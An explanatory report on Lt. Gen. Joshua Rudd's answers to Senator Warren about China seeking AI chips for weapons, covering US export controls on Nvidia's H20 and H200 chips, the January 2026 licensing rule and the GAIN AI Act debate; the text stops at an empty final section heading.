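# Joshua Rudd's warning that China seeks AI chips for weapons

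## Background: AI chips and the US limits on selling them to China

In February 2026 Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd answered written questions from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. President Donald Trump had nominated him to lead the National Security Agency (the US electronic spy agency) and Cyber Command (the military command for operations on computer networks). Rudd agreed that China is "aggressively" seeking advanced AI chips to speed up its development of AI-enhanced weapons, as Chalfant reported in *NSA pick warns of China pursuing AI chips for weapons* (2026). These weapons, or the systems that direct them, use AI for some of the sensing, targeting, steering or deciding. Two months earlier Trump had announced that the American company Nvidia could sell China one of its stronger AI chips, the H200. Warren and other lawmakers wanted tighter limits.

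### AI chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor designed to do many calculations at once. An AI model is a huge collection of numbers, and running it means repeatedly multiplying large grids of those numbers. Most of the multiplications don't depend on each other, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them in turn. The best-known AI chips grew out of the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which companies first made to draw images on screens, and Nvidia is the leading maker. The same design also suits other heavy computation. In *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen of CSIS gives simulating hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons as examples.

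Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and inference is the computation that runs it once it exists. Two properties of a chip largely decide how good it is at either, as McGuire explains in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. One is processing performance, the number of calculations the chip completes each second. The other is memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move in and out each second. Training needs a lot of both. For inference, bandwidth often matters more, because the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory again and again as it writes its answer. The H200 holds 141 gigabytes of memory and moves 4.8 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia, so it can read through its whole memory about 34 times a second. A model that filled the memory and needed every number for every word could therefore give a single user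 at most 34 words a second, however fast the chip calculates. (It could serve many users in the same pass, which is how companies make inference pay.)

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that run together for weeks or months and constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between chips matters too. According to McGuire, the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. In June 2025 Colossus, the data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, held 150,000 H100s (the H200's predecessor), 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer chips, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by Khan, Burga and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. Inference also takes large numbers of chips once millions of people use a model.

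A buyer with weaker chips can make up some of the difference by buying more of them, though this takes more money and electricity. Limiting the quality of each chip therefore only partly limits a rival's computing power, and the number of chips sold can matter as much.

### How an export license works

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, including those on AI chips, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, which it defines by technical measurements. An exporter checks whether its product is on the list and whether selling it to a particular destination or customer requires a license. If so, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides together with other government departments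 and may attach conditions. The rules also cover some products that factories outside the United States make with American technology. This matters for Nvidia's chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

BIS publishes in advance how it will judge license applications. A "presumption of denial" means it will probably refuse unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise, while "case-by-case review" means officials weigh each application on its facts. Moving from the first policy to the second can reopen a market without removing anything from the control list, as happened with the H200.

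The US government can require a license for sales to particular buyers or to a whole country. Under a ban on military buyers, the exporter must refuse the armed forces, known weapons institutes and companies on a published blacklist, the Entity List, but can sell to anyone else in China. A country-wide limit requires the exporter to ask permission for every Chinese customer, including a hospital or a video company. A ban on military buyers disrupts much less ordinary trade, but it works only if the seller can tell where the chips will end up.

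Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing on civilian companies, universities and technology for military purposes. It is the main reason US officials stopped trusting sellers to know whether their products would be used for a forbidden purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) described a Chinese government spending heavily to remove the barriers separating civilian research and business from the armed forces and arms industry. According to the document, existing rules generally applied to Americans who helped Chinese chipmakers only if they knew they were contributing to a forbidden use, and fusion made such uses harder to recognize.

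In the CSIS essay, Allen applies the same reasoning to the chips themselves. Allen accepts that American companies obeyed the older ban on military customers, but argues, partly from published Chinese military purchasing contracts, that networks of resellers inside China got the chips to the military anyway. In Allen's account, the ban failed after the first sale because the American sellers could not see these resales.

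### From the first controls to the H200 announcement

The US first limited AI chip sales to all of China in the second half of 2022. In August, the government told Nvidia that it would need licenses to ship its two best data-center chips, the A100 and H100, to China, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). On October 7, BIS announced general rules covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines, with a presumption of denial for most license applications.

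BIS justified the controls mainly on military grounds. In its 2022 rule, it linked advanced chips and supercomputers to faster and more accurate Chinese military decisions, planning and logistics, to autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The Japan Times reported that officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council saw the controls partly as arms control, because without the chips China might build AI-driven weapons more slowly, which would give governments time to agree on rules for them.

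The controls also had a broader aim. In a public briefing that month, BIS tied them to a goal set by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). If the purpose is to keep chips out of weapons programs, a sale to a civilian company that does not pass them on does little harm. But any large sale does some harm to the goal of staying ahead of China as a whole, whoever the customer is.

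Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower links to other chips, which put them just inside the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap. It stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict and added a test of processing performance relative to chip size, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). BIS also required licenses for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, so that a Chinese firm could not order through a foreign branch.

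That update, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), described how China trains AI models on advanced chips and how the models help to design and operate weapons. It also recorded an early version of the argument against the controls. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods. BIS replied that it also worried about disadvantaging American companies and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible.

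Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, a Hopper chip with much of its processing performance removed. (The Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200; Blackwell is the next generation.) Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025. The government stopped the trade before the quarter ended, telling Nvidia on April 9 that the H20 now needed a license too. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, linked the decision to worries that the H20's fast connections would make it suitable for supercomputers.

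The Trump administration reversed course in August 2025 and granted some H20 licenses. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue, but they never published a regulation requiring this. Nvidia earned only about $60 million in H20 revenue under those licenses, according to its annual report. By then the Chinese government had its own objections to the H20 and was telling companies not to buy it, according to Albergotti's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2025).

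In November 2025 the administration decided against exporting a stronger chip, the B30A, a Blackwell model proposed for the Chinese market. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, and that other American chipmakers would get the same treatment. TRT World's *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China* (2025) quotes the condition in Trump's post that "25% will be paid to the United States of America."

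### The H200 beside the H20 and the B300

US rules grade a chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it completes per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Lenovo Press lists the H200 at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 15,840 (990 × 16). *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* reports the same score. Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high, but those include the gain from a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation.

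The table places the H200 between the H20 and the B300, the flagship Blackwell chip at the time. The B300 figures are approximate because they are derived from two comparisons. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* rates the B30A at more than 12 times the H20, and Khan and colleagues describe the B30A as roughly half a B300.

| | H20 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
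| Generation | Hopper, weakened for China | Hopper | Blackwell |
| Total processing performance | about 2,400 | 15,840 | about 60,000 |
| Compared with the H20 | 1 | over 6 times | about 25 times |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4.0 | 4.8 | about 8 |
| Shortest numbers it can calculate with | 8 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| US review of sales to China from January 2026 | case by case | case by case | presumption of denial |

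The H200 is much better than the H20 for training but has only slightly more memory bandwidth. Nvidia had reduced the H20's processing power but kept its memory fast, so the H20 was already competitive for some kinds of inference.

How much faster the B300 is than the H200 depends on the number format. The B300 is fastest with 4-bit numbers, which are quick to process but introduce more errors, and in late 2025 Khan and colleagues knew of no leading company that trained large models with them to full effect. With 8-bit numbers, the B300 is about two and a half times as fast as the H200, but it also costs more. Khan and colleagues estimate that a Chinese developer could match an American training cluster by using H200s and paying around 50% more, and that the two chips offer nearly the same value for money for many inference jobs. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, but in December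 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into policy on January 15, 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits, while Nvidia's B30A exceeds the score limit at around 30,000. Exporters also have to certify that they meet conditions on American supply, customer screening and independent testing.

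The country-wide license requirement stayed in force. The easing covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in most other countries. In a BIS statement, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees the bureau, defended the change, arguing that controls should change with the technology and that H200 sales under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology.

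The US government collects the 25% payment as a tariff when Nvidia's chips enter the country. The chips are made abroad, and the license requires an inspection in the United States before they go on to China.

In February 2026 Nvidia received a license to ship small numbers of H200 chips to specific customers in China. When it wrote its annual report, it had not yet earned anything from H200 sales under the program and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Rudd's answers to Warren became public on February 11.

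## What Rudd told Senator Warren

When Rudd answered Warren's questions, he was deputy commander of US Indo-Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region that includes China. He joined the Army through a university officer-training program, started in logistics and moved to Special Forces as a captain. He then spent more than 25 years leading special operations missions, according to his opening statement in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2026). He had worked in the Indo-Pacific for the previous six and a half years, including as commander of special operations forces in the Pacific and chief of staff of Indo-Pacific Command.

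### The two jobs and the doubts about Rudd

The NSA gathers signals intelligence, which is intelligence from foreign communications and other electronic signals. It also protects the computer systems that carry the government's most sensitive information. Cyber Command, created in 2010, defends the military's own networks, supports forces in combat and attacks adversaries' networks when ordered to. One officer leads both, an arrangement known as the "dual hat".

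The main argument for a single leader is that the two organizations often work on the same foreign networks, where a spy agency usually wants to stay unnoticed but a military command may want to shut the network down. A single leader can settle such conflicts quickly. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), Rudd wrote that a split could slow operations and pull intelligence priorities away from military needs, though it might also let each organization concentrate on its own mission.

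Neither post includes power over export licenses, which BIS controls. But the NSA can influence licensing decisions with its intelligence, for example by finding out who in China is buying chips and why. Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, made a similar request at its January 29 hearing. He wanted the NSA to target adversaries' technological advances better and build strong relationships across the government, including with the Commerce Department.

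Many of the senators' doubts were about Rudd's experience. The NSA had lacked a permanent director since Trump fired Gen. Timothy Haugh in 2025 (Newsday, 2026). Haugh had spent 31 years in intelligence posts, according to written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2023). Rudd had used intelligence throughout his career but had not specialized in producing it. At his first hearing, on January 15, Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told him that his background did not include expertise in cyber operations or signals intelligence. Rudd planned to draw on his military background and the advice of current officials, according to The Record's *NSA, Cyber Command nominee defends record during Senate hearing*.

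Rudd also stopped short of endorsing proposals for more aggressive cyber responses to China, according to Defense One's *Rudd defends qualifications to lead NSA, Cyber Command at confirmation hearing* (2026). The transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nominations* (2026) shows that early in the hearing the Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, interrupted to tell Rudd and another nominee that they were allowed to say how they felt about the jobs, because the committee had not yet heard any answers on that.

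### The seven questions

Warren sits on the Armed Services Committee and is also the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which handles export controls. She published seven of her written questions on AI and technology, with Rudd's answers, on February 11 in the Senate Banking Committee's *In Responses to Warren, Trump CYBERCOM and NSA Nominee Warns About China* (2026). In order, they were:

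1. Are advanced AI chips the building blocks of AI superiority, and are they integral to modern military applications? Rudd said yes to both. He gave unmanned systems, cyber defense, logistics and battlefield intelligence as examples.
2. Does the Pentagon suffer if it and its weapons suppliers have to wait weeks or months for the latest chips? Rudd wrote that such delays would "undoubtedly" do harm, by holding up projects such as autonomous drones and giving adversaries a chance to move faster.
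3. Does it hurt the Pentagon if chip companies put their access to China's market ahead of supplying American companies, national laboratories and startups? Rudd replied that this "could impair military procurement, but I am not aware of this occurring."
4. Is China seeking advanced AI chips that could speed up its work on AI-enhanced weapons? Rudd agreed, and said he would keep moving Cyber Command forward to meet the challenge.
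5. Is China's access to Nvidia's H200 a vulnerability for US national security and for the military's readiness? Rudd wrote that the military had to keep pace with industry, and that he would go on working with American chipmakers.
6. How does competition in the technology sector affect the Pentagon's cyber purchases and strategy? Rudd thought it brought better and cheaper tools. He recommended promoting competition at home while guarding against too much reliance on foreign suppliers.
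7. Does the Pentagon's cyber program benefit from that competition? Rudd said it did, and mentioned defensive tools and encryption.

The second and third questions follow the reasoning behind a bill that Warren had introduced with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. The argument depends on the premises that waiting for chips harms the military and that sales to China make American buyers wait. Rudd accepted the first premise and declined to confirm the second. His answer is only weak evidence against the second, since a deputy commander in the Pacific doesn't manage the Pentagon's chip supply and might not hear of a shortage. But Warren can't cite him for the claim that Chinese orders were crowding out American ones.

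### The wording of the fourth answer

Rudd's fourth answer got most of the attention. Warren had asked whether China was seeking chips that "could accelerate" its weapons work. Rudd wrote, "I agree that China is aggressively seeking to acquire advanced AI chips", and said the reason was "to accelerate its development of AI-enhanced weapons." He went further than the question by adding "aggressively" and by presenting a possible effect of the chips as China's purpose in seeking them.

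The change matters because the two claims need different evidence. To show that chips could speed up weapons work, one needs only evidence that they are useful for it and that some might reach the people doing it. A chip that a video company buys for its own business could meet that test if an arms laboratory later rents time on it. A claim about purpose needs evidence of what the buyers intend, such as military purchase orders, government plans or intercepted messages. Rudd cited no such evidence. He also did not say who in China was seeking the chips, which could be the armed forces, the arms industry, the government or commercial companies.

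Rudd may not have meant that building weapons is China's only reason for wanting chips, or even its main one. He, or whoever helped him draft the answer, may simply have shortened Warren's sentence without meaning to strengthen it. The word "aggressively" may not mean much either, since his second answer used "undoubtedly" where a plain yes would have done.

Rudd's answer also did not mention soldiers, although Warren's question described weapons that "could someday be deployed against American soldiers". She quoted that phrase and the rest of the description of China's weapons work without naming a source. The quotation spells "A.I." with periods, as The New York Times does, so it seems more likely to come from a news article than an intelligence report, though the spelling alone doesn't prove it. Warren did not present the passage as an intelligence finding, and Rudd did not add one.

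The headline that Warren's office put on the exchange calls the chips American, but neither the fourth question nor the fourth answer does. The next day, *China seeks US AI chips for weapons*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, also described Rudd as warning about American chips, although it then quoted his actual sentence. The table shows how the claim changed.

| | Whose chips | China's effort | Connection with weapons |
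|---|---|---|---|
| Warren's question | not stated | "seeking" | the chips could speed up weapons work |
| Rudd's answer | not stated | "aggressively seeking" | speeding up weapons work is the purpose |
| Warren's headline | American | "seeking" | none stated |
| IANS | American | "aggressively seeking" | the chips would power new weapons |

Warren and IANS had some reason to read the answer this way, because the next question was about an Nvidia chip and the exchange took place during a dispute over Nvidia's sales. Rudd wrote of "American AI chips" in his fifth answer, but only to say how fast companies were designing them.

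Still, seeking AI chips is different from seeking American ones, since China also makes AI chips and can seek them aggressively by building up its own supply. In the article that broke the story, Chalfant noted that Beijing had limited purchases of the H200 while it developed its own industry. Those limits fit what Rudd wrote more easily than they fit a headline about China seeking American chips.

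Warren and Chalfant both called the answer a warning. The word fairly describes what Rudd said, but it could suggest that he raised the matter himself. Chalfant's short article quoted only the fourth answer and left out what Rudd said when Warren asked about the H200 directly.

### The question about the H200

Warren's fifth question was the one about the policy dispute. She noted that the administration was about to approve H200 sales, and that its own Justice Department had called the chips "integral to modern military applications" in a smuggling case. She then asked whether Chinese access to them was a vulnerability.

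Warren had prepared for this with her first question, which used the same words about advanced AI chips in general. Rudd repeated them when he agreed with her. By the fifth question, he had accepted that these chips are integral to modern military applications and that China wants them for weapons. He could easily have gone on to say that selling China a powerful one creates a vulnerability, but he didn't. His reply is about how quickly American companies design chips and the military's need to keep up with them, and it doesn't mention China or the H200.

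Rudd's silence doesn't mean he disagreed, but someone could accept both of the earlier answers and still support the sales. They might think that the H200 is no longer advanced enough to matter, that China would get similar computing power anyway, or that the sales bring the United States a benefit worth the risk. Rudd made none of these arguments. He also didn't say that the sales were safe or that the government should stop them.

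Rudd had reason to avoid the question. Trump had both nominated him and announced the H200 sales, so a yes would have put a serving officer in open disagreement with the president. A no would have been hard to reconcile with Rudd's previous answer and might have lost him votes in the Senate. At the January 15 hearing, he had agreed to give his personal views when asked, even if they differed from the administration's. Two weeks later, he promised Warner that he would be candid with policymakers even when they did not want to hear it. Warren's fifth question was an occasion for such candor, but Rudd did not give a view on the sale in his answer.

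### What he had already said about China and AI

Before the January 15 hearing, Rudd filled in a questionnaire from the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*. In Question 105, the committee asked how he would assess the AI capabilities of US adversaries and close competitors. The question did not suggest an answer or mention chips.

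Rudd replied that he knew from his work as deputy commander that China in particular was spending enormous national resources to lead the world in AI. He wrote that US adversaries and competitors were "intent on applying the technology for military purposes with few legal or policy checks." He said the United States "must assume" they were pursuing AI at least as urgently as Americans were, and called the contest a race.

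This answer is better evidence of Rudd's own opinion than his answer to Warren, because an open question let him choose what to say. He was also more careful here. He wrote "I know" about China's spending and military intentions, and tied that knowledge to his job. He presented China's urgency as an assumption to plan around, which a military officer might sensibly make without proof.

Rudd had already said in the questionnaire, unprompted, that China means to use AI for military purposes, which supports part of his later answer. The claim that China is seeking chips for that purpose appears only in his reply to Warren, whose question had mentioned both chips and weapons. The two statements are consistent, since a military that wants AI will also want the chips it requires. But any informed reader could make that inference, and it doesn't tell us how much of China's demand for chips comes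 from its weapons programs.

Rudd said little more about the subject elsewhere. On January 15, Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, told him she expected adversaries to build AI into their weapons and asked what Indo-Pacific Command had learned from adopting AI. He replied by discussing training and leadership. On January 29, Mike Rounds of South Dakota asked whether an American decision to go slowly on military AI would stop an adversary from moving quickly. Rudd said it wouldn't and that the United States had to speed up. His two sets of written answers to the Intelligence Committee don't mention chips, because nobody on the committee asked about them in writing.

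### How much the statement is worth as evidence

The best reason to take Rudd's word seriously is the job he held at Indo-Pacific Command, which prepares for a possible war with China and whose senior officers read secret intelligence about Chinese forces. Rudd told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the command relied heavily on the NSA's analysis to understand its adversaries' intentions and capabilities. He may well have seen reports on what the Chinese military was buying. He also tended to admit when he did not know something. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Lt. Gen. Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), he said he had "limited familiarity" with the NSA's purchases of commercial data, and he hedged his third answer to Warren in a similar way, but not his fourth.

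But there is no way to tell whether he drew on intelligence for his answer. He named no report, program, purchase or weapon. Some of his written answers were plainly stock text, since the paragraph describing the NSA director's duties is almost identical in the questionnaires for the two committees. BIS had been linking advanced chips to Chinese weapons since 2022, so Rudd could have written his answer from public documents.

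We can't learn much from Rudd's answer about what evidence he had seen, because he would probably have written much the same thing without any special evidence. Warren's question contained the answer she wanted, many members of both parties already believed it, and agreeing committed him to no policy. A nominee for this post would have had to be unusually well informed or unusually bold to reply that China did not want AI chips for weapons.

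The statement adds little to what was already public about China's chip buying, but it is more informative about the politics in Washington. Two months after Trump changed policy by announcing the H200 sales, his nominee for one of the most important intelligence posts in the government could still say that China wanted such chips for weapons, the main premise of the case against the sales.

### Confirmation and later statements

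Rudd's answers are undated. The fifth question describes the administration as about to approve H200 sales, which fits any time between Trump's announcement in December and the first licenses in February. The exchange therefore doesn't show whether he replied before or after the votes on his nomination in the Armed Services Committee, which considered it first, and the Intelligence Committee. He did reply before the full Senate voted, since he wrote about what he would do "if confirmed".

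He got them, and by April 28, 2026 he had taken command as a full general. That day he testified about Cyber Command's budget and readiness. Banks, the Republican who backed the chip-priority bill with Warren, brought up China and AI again. The exchange is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026).

Banks first asked how the PLA was using AI in its operations. Rudd said he would rather give the details in a closed session. Banks pressed him to say at least whether the PLA was using AI, and Rudd answered that this was "quite clear". He also agreed that it was fair to call the technology "dual-use", meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes. These replies support the view that China's military uses AI, but Rudd said nothing about the chips that AI runs on.

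Banks then asked how important it was for the United States to have more and better high-end chips than China. Rudd said he would "take that category more broadly", and that the country needed a technological advantage in every part of warfare. When Banks asked what would happen if the country lost that advantage, Rudd replied that his team would do everything it could to prevent that, and that "we'll be okay" if it pressed hard enough.

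Rudd answered other specific questions the same way that afternoon. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked whether the NSA or Cyber Command was testing Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. Rudd did not want to discuss a particular model and said they were looking at all the powerful ones. When she asked whether Chinese cars were a threat to military bases, he said the military should take account of any technology that might be. He seems to answer questions about specific products in general terms when he speaks in public, out of habit or at least as a precaution. His silence on the H200 is therefore weaker evidence that he privately doubts the sale.

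The United States can keep an advantage in chips by developing and adopting better ones faster or by holding China back. Rudd talked only about the first approach in his fifth answer to Warren and in his replies to Banks. People on either side of the export dispute want the United States to move faster, so they could all agree with him. Warren also attended the April hearing, but she used her time to ask another witness about brain injuries among the troops.

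## The case for keeping the chips from China

Rudd agreed with Warren that China wants AI chips for weapons. That alone doesn't settle whether the United States should refuse to sell them. A country can want something for its weapons without gaining much from it, and the likeliest buyers of the H200 were Chinese internet companies. People who want to withhold the chips therefore rely on a longer argument:

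1. A country's computing power limits how far its AI can advance, and China is short of it.
2. Better AI makes better weapons.
3. Because of military-civil fusion, chips sold to a Chinese company can end up serving the PLA.
4. The seller therefore can't rely on a buyer's promise of civilian use, and shouldn't sell.

Democrats and Republicans in Congress make this argument, as do former officials and think-tank analysts, but they lean on different parts of it.

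### Computing power and weapons

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, bases his case mainly on computing power. He made it in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 12, 2025, four days after Trump announced the H200 sales (House Select Committee on China, 2025). According to press reports, the White House had approved the sales partly because Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, seemed to be catching up. Its CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips.

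Moolenaar replied that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to do it (384 against 72). He thought total computing power mattered far more than the speed of one system, and he put the American share of the world's total at roughly 75%. He also doubted that Huawei could make enough chips. Key parts of its best chip, the 910C, had come from Taiwan and South Korea, and the planned successor, which a Chinese factory would make, was worse.

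In the letter, Moolenaar defended the American lead in AI as a whole and didn't mention weapons or China's military, so he didn't have to trace any chip to the PLA. But his case depends heavily on Huawei's output, because withholding the H200 hurts China little if Huawei can make up the shortfall.

In The Dispatch's *America Hands China an AI Advantage*, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes executives of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the Chinese internet giant Tencent, who each named a lack of chips as their main problem. This is fairly good evidence of the shortage, since Chinese executives have little reason to advertise that American controls are working.

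In his essay for CSIS, Allen uses the Pentagon's experience to illustrate why armed forces need computing power for AI. In 2017, through Project Maven, its first big effort to adopt AI, the Pentagon found that its existing computers were unsuited to the work. It had to buy large numbers of GPUs, and a significant share of the project's budget, which eventually passed $250 million a year, went into computing infrastructure. Allen argues that the PLA started its own AI program at about the same time and had the same need, when no Chinese company made such chips.

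Maven illustrates why a military that adopts AI needs AI chips, but it is less clear that it needs very many. Even Maven's annual budget would have paid for only a small part of a data center like Colossus. If the PLA's direct needs are similar, smugglers might be able to meet them, and export controls would slow its weapons development mainly by holding back the civilian companies whose AI it borrows.

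Supporters of the controls usually spend little time on the claim that better AI makes better weapons, perhaps because few people in Washington dispute it. Sobolik gives more examples than most, including a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back that took part in a Chinese exercise with Cambodia in 2024. Sobolik also cites the Pentagon's use of supercomputers to develop the bombs it dropped on Iran's underground nuclear sites. But a robot dog doesn't need a data center to carry a rifle, and designing a bomb on a supercomputer is simulation, which may involve no AI. The claim needs outside evidence about which weapons improve, by how much, and with which chips.

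### Civilian buyers and their promises

Warren and Banks place more emphasis on military-civil fusion and the unreliability of promises. They wrote to Lutnick in March 2026, after prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send China about $510 million of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Banks and Warren Urge Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Suspend or Reconsider* (2026), they argue that military-civil fusion means chips bought for commercial AI work "can be redirected to serve the People's Liberation Army."

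Only evidence of actual purchases and projects could show how often this happens, not just that it can. Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), try to provide such evidence. Their *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips* (2025), published by CSET, opposes looser controls and points to new evidence that China's military was acquiring and using American chips.

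In the summer of 2025, a group of former Trump administration officials and security specialists, including Sobolik, had made the broader prediction in a letter to Lutnick about the H20 that the PLA would use both the chip "and the AI models it supports". If they are right about the models, the PLA could benefit without having any of the chips itself. A Chinese company could buy H200s legally, keep them all in its own building and train a model that the military then adopts. Customer screening and inspections would not catch this, because no one would have broken a promise about the chips.

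I think that is the best argument for limiting sales to the whole country.

The case for keeping the chips from China has a limit, though, because the PLA can use any model published for anyone to download, no matter who trained it or on which chips.

Banks and Warren also distrust the sellers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. After the Super Micro charges, the senators argued that BIS could no longer base its decisions on assurances from executives with money at stake. They found it "extremely implausible" that Nvidia could police chips inside China if it couldn't stop customers elsewhere from sending them there.

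Smuggling isn't an exact comparison for licensed sales, because a smuggler hides the destination from Nvidia, whereas a licensed buyer in China has to identify itself before the sale. In January 2026 a defender of the H200 rule made a similar point, noting that it barred military users and limited remote access, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, answered with another smuggling case, involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Even with those limits, a licensed sale puts the chips in China from the start, where American officials have little power to check on them.

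Warren doubts that BIS could enforce the promises anyway. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff and that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 9, 2025. It had added 465 entries in 2023. (She later refers to four additions in 2026, but seems to mean the four regulatory notices she mentioned earlier.) She also complained that the average license took 62 days, up from 38 in 2023. Slow licensing hurts American exporters and doesn't in itself help China, but it is consistent with her view that the agency can't keep up.

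When the administration moved to reopen H20 sales in July 2025, senior Democrats including Warren, Reed, Warner, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons accused it of bargaining over export controls in trade talks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025).

### The supply argument

Warren and Banks also argue that a chip sold to China may be one that an American company or weapons maker is waiting for, because factories can make only so many advanced chips at a time. This argument would hold even if China used none of the chips for weapons.

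Their remedy was the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which would give American buyers first refusal. Before selling advanced data-center chips to a buyer from China or another "country of concern", a company would have to offer them publicly and give Americans at least 15 business days to ask for them. It would have to favor any American who then took real steps to complete a purchase within another 15 business days. When it applied for an export license, the company would have to certify that it had done this and that:

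- it had no backlog of American orders for that chip, or for a comparable one that relied on much the same production process or supplies;
- it could not foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or cutting production capacity for Americans, in the following 12 months;
- it was not offering foreigners better prices or terms.

BIS would have to refuse a license to any applicant that did not certify all this.

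The clause about comparable chips could matter most. If the H200 and a Blackwell chip competed for the same production capacity, unfilled American orders for Blackwell could block H200 sales to China even if no American wanted an H200. The bill would also cover chips much less powerful than the H200, because it applies to any data-center chip with at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H20 has about 4,000. The bill would therefore work almost like a ban during a severe shortage but add little more than paperwork when chips were plentiful.

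The bill counts an order as part of a backlog only if the seller can't fill it within "commercially standard" delivery times. If every buyer in the industry waits nine months, a company might argue that nine months is standard and that it has no backlog.

In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), Nvidia said its worldwide sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" and expand the market for many American businesses. In Gizmodo's *Nvidia Hates the GAIN AI Act*, a spokesperson said the company never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. CSIS published both Allen's case for the controls and *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, an essay that calls the bill protectionism and says there is no shortage. But the essay cites as evidence an assurance from Nvidia, which has an interest in the outcome.

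The evidence on the other side is thin too. Rudd thought that waiting for chips would harm the Pentagon, but he wasn't aware of companies putting China first. Settling the matter would require order books and delivery times, which chip companies mostly don't publish.

Both sides could be right over different periods. Over a few months, a chipmaker can't easily get more factory capacity or memory, so if it has sold everything it can make, a chip for China means one fewer for another buyer. Over several years, revenue from China could help pay for more production. The supply argument is strongest when demand is rising faster than factories can expand.

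The argument for putting American buyers first is weaker when applied to weapons. The GAIN AI Act doesn't mention weapons makers, and it gives officials no power to choose among American buyers who want the same chips. A chip kept from Tencent could go to an American advertising company while an American drone maker still waits for one.

The administration opposed the bill but adopted part of the idea. Under the January 2026 rule, companies that want to export the H200 must show that doing so won't reduce the supply for American customers, a condition BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The companies don't have to offer the chips to Americans first.

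### The fight over the license records

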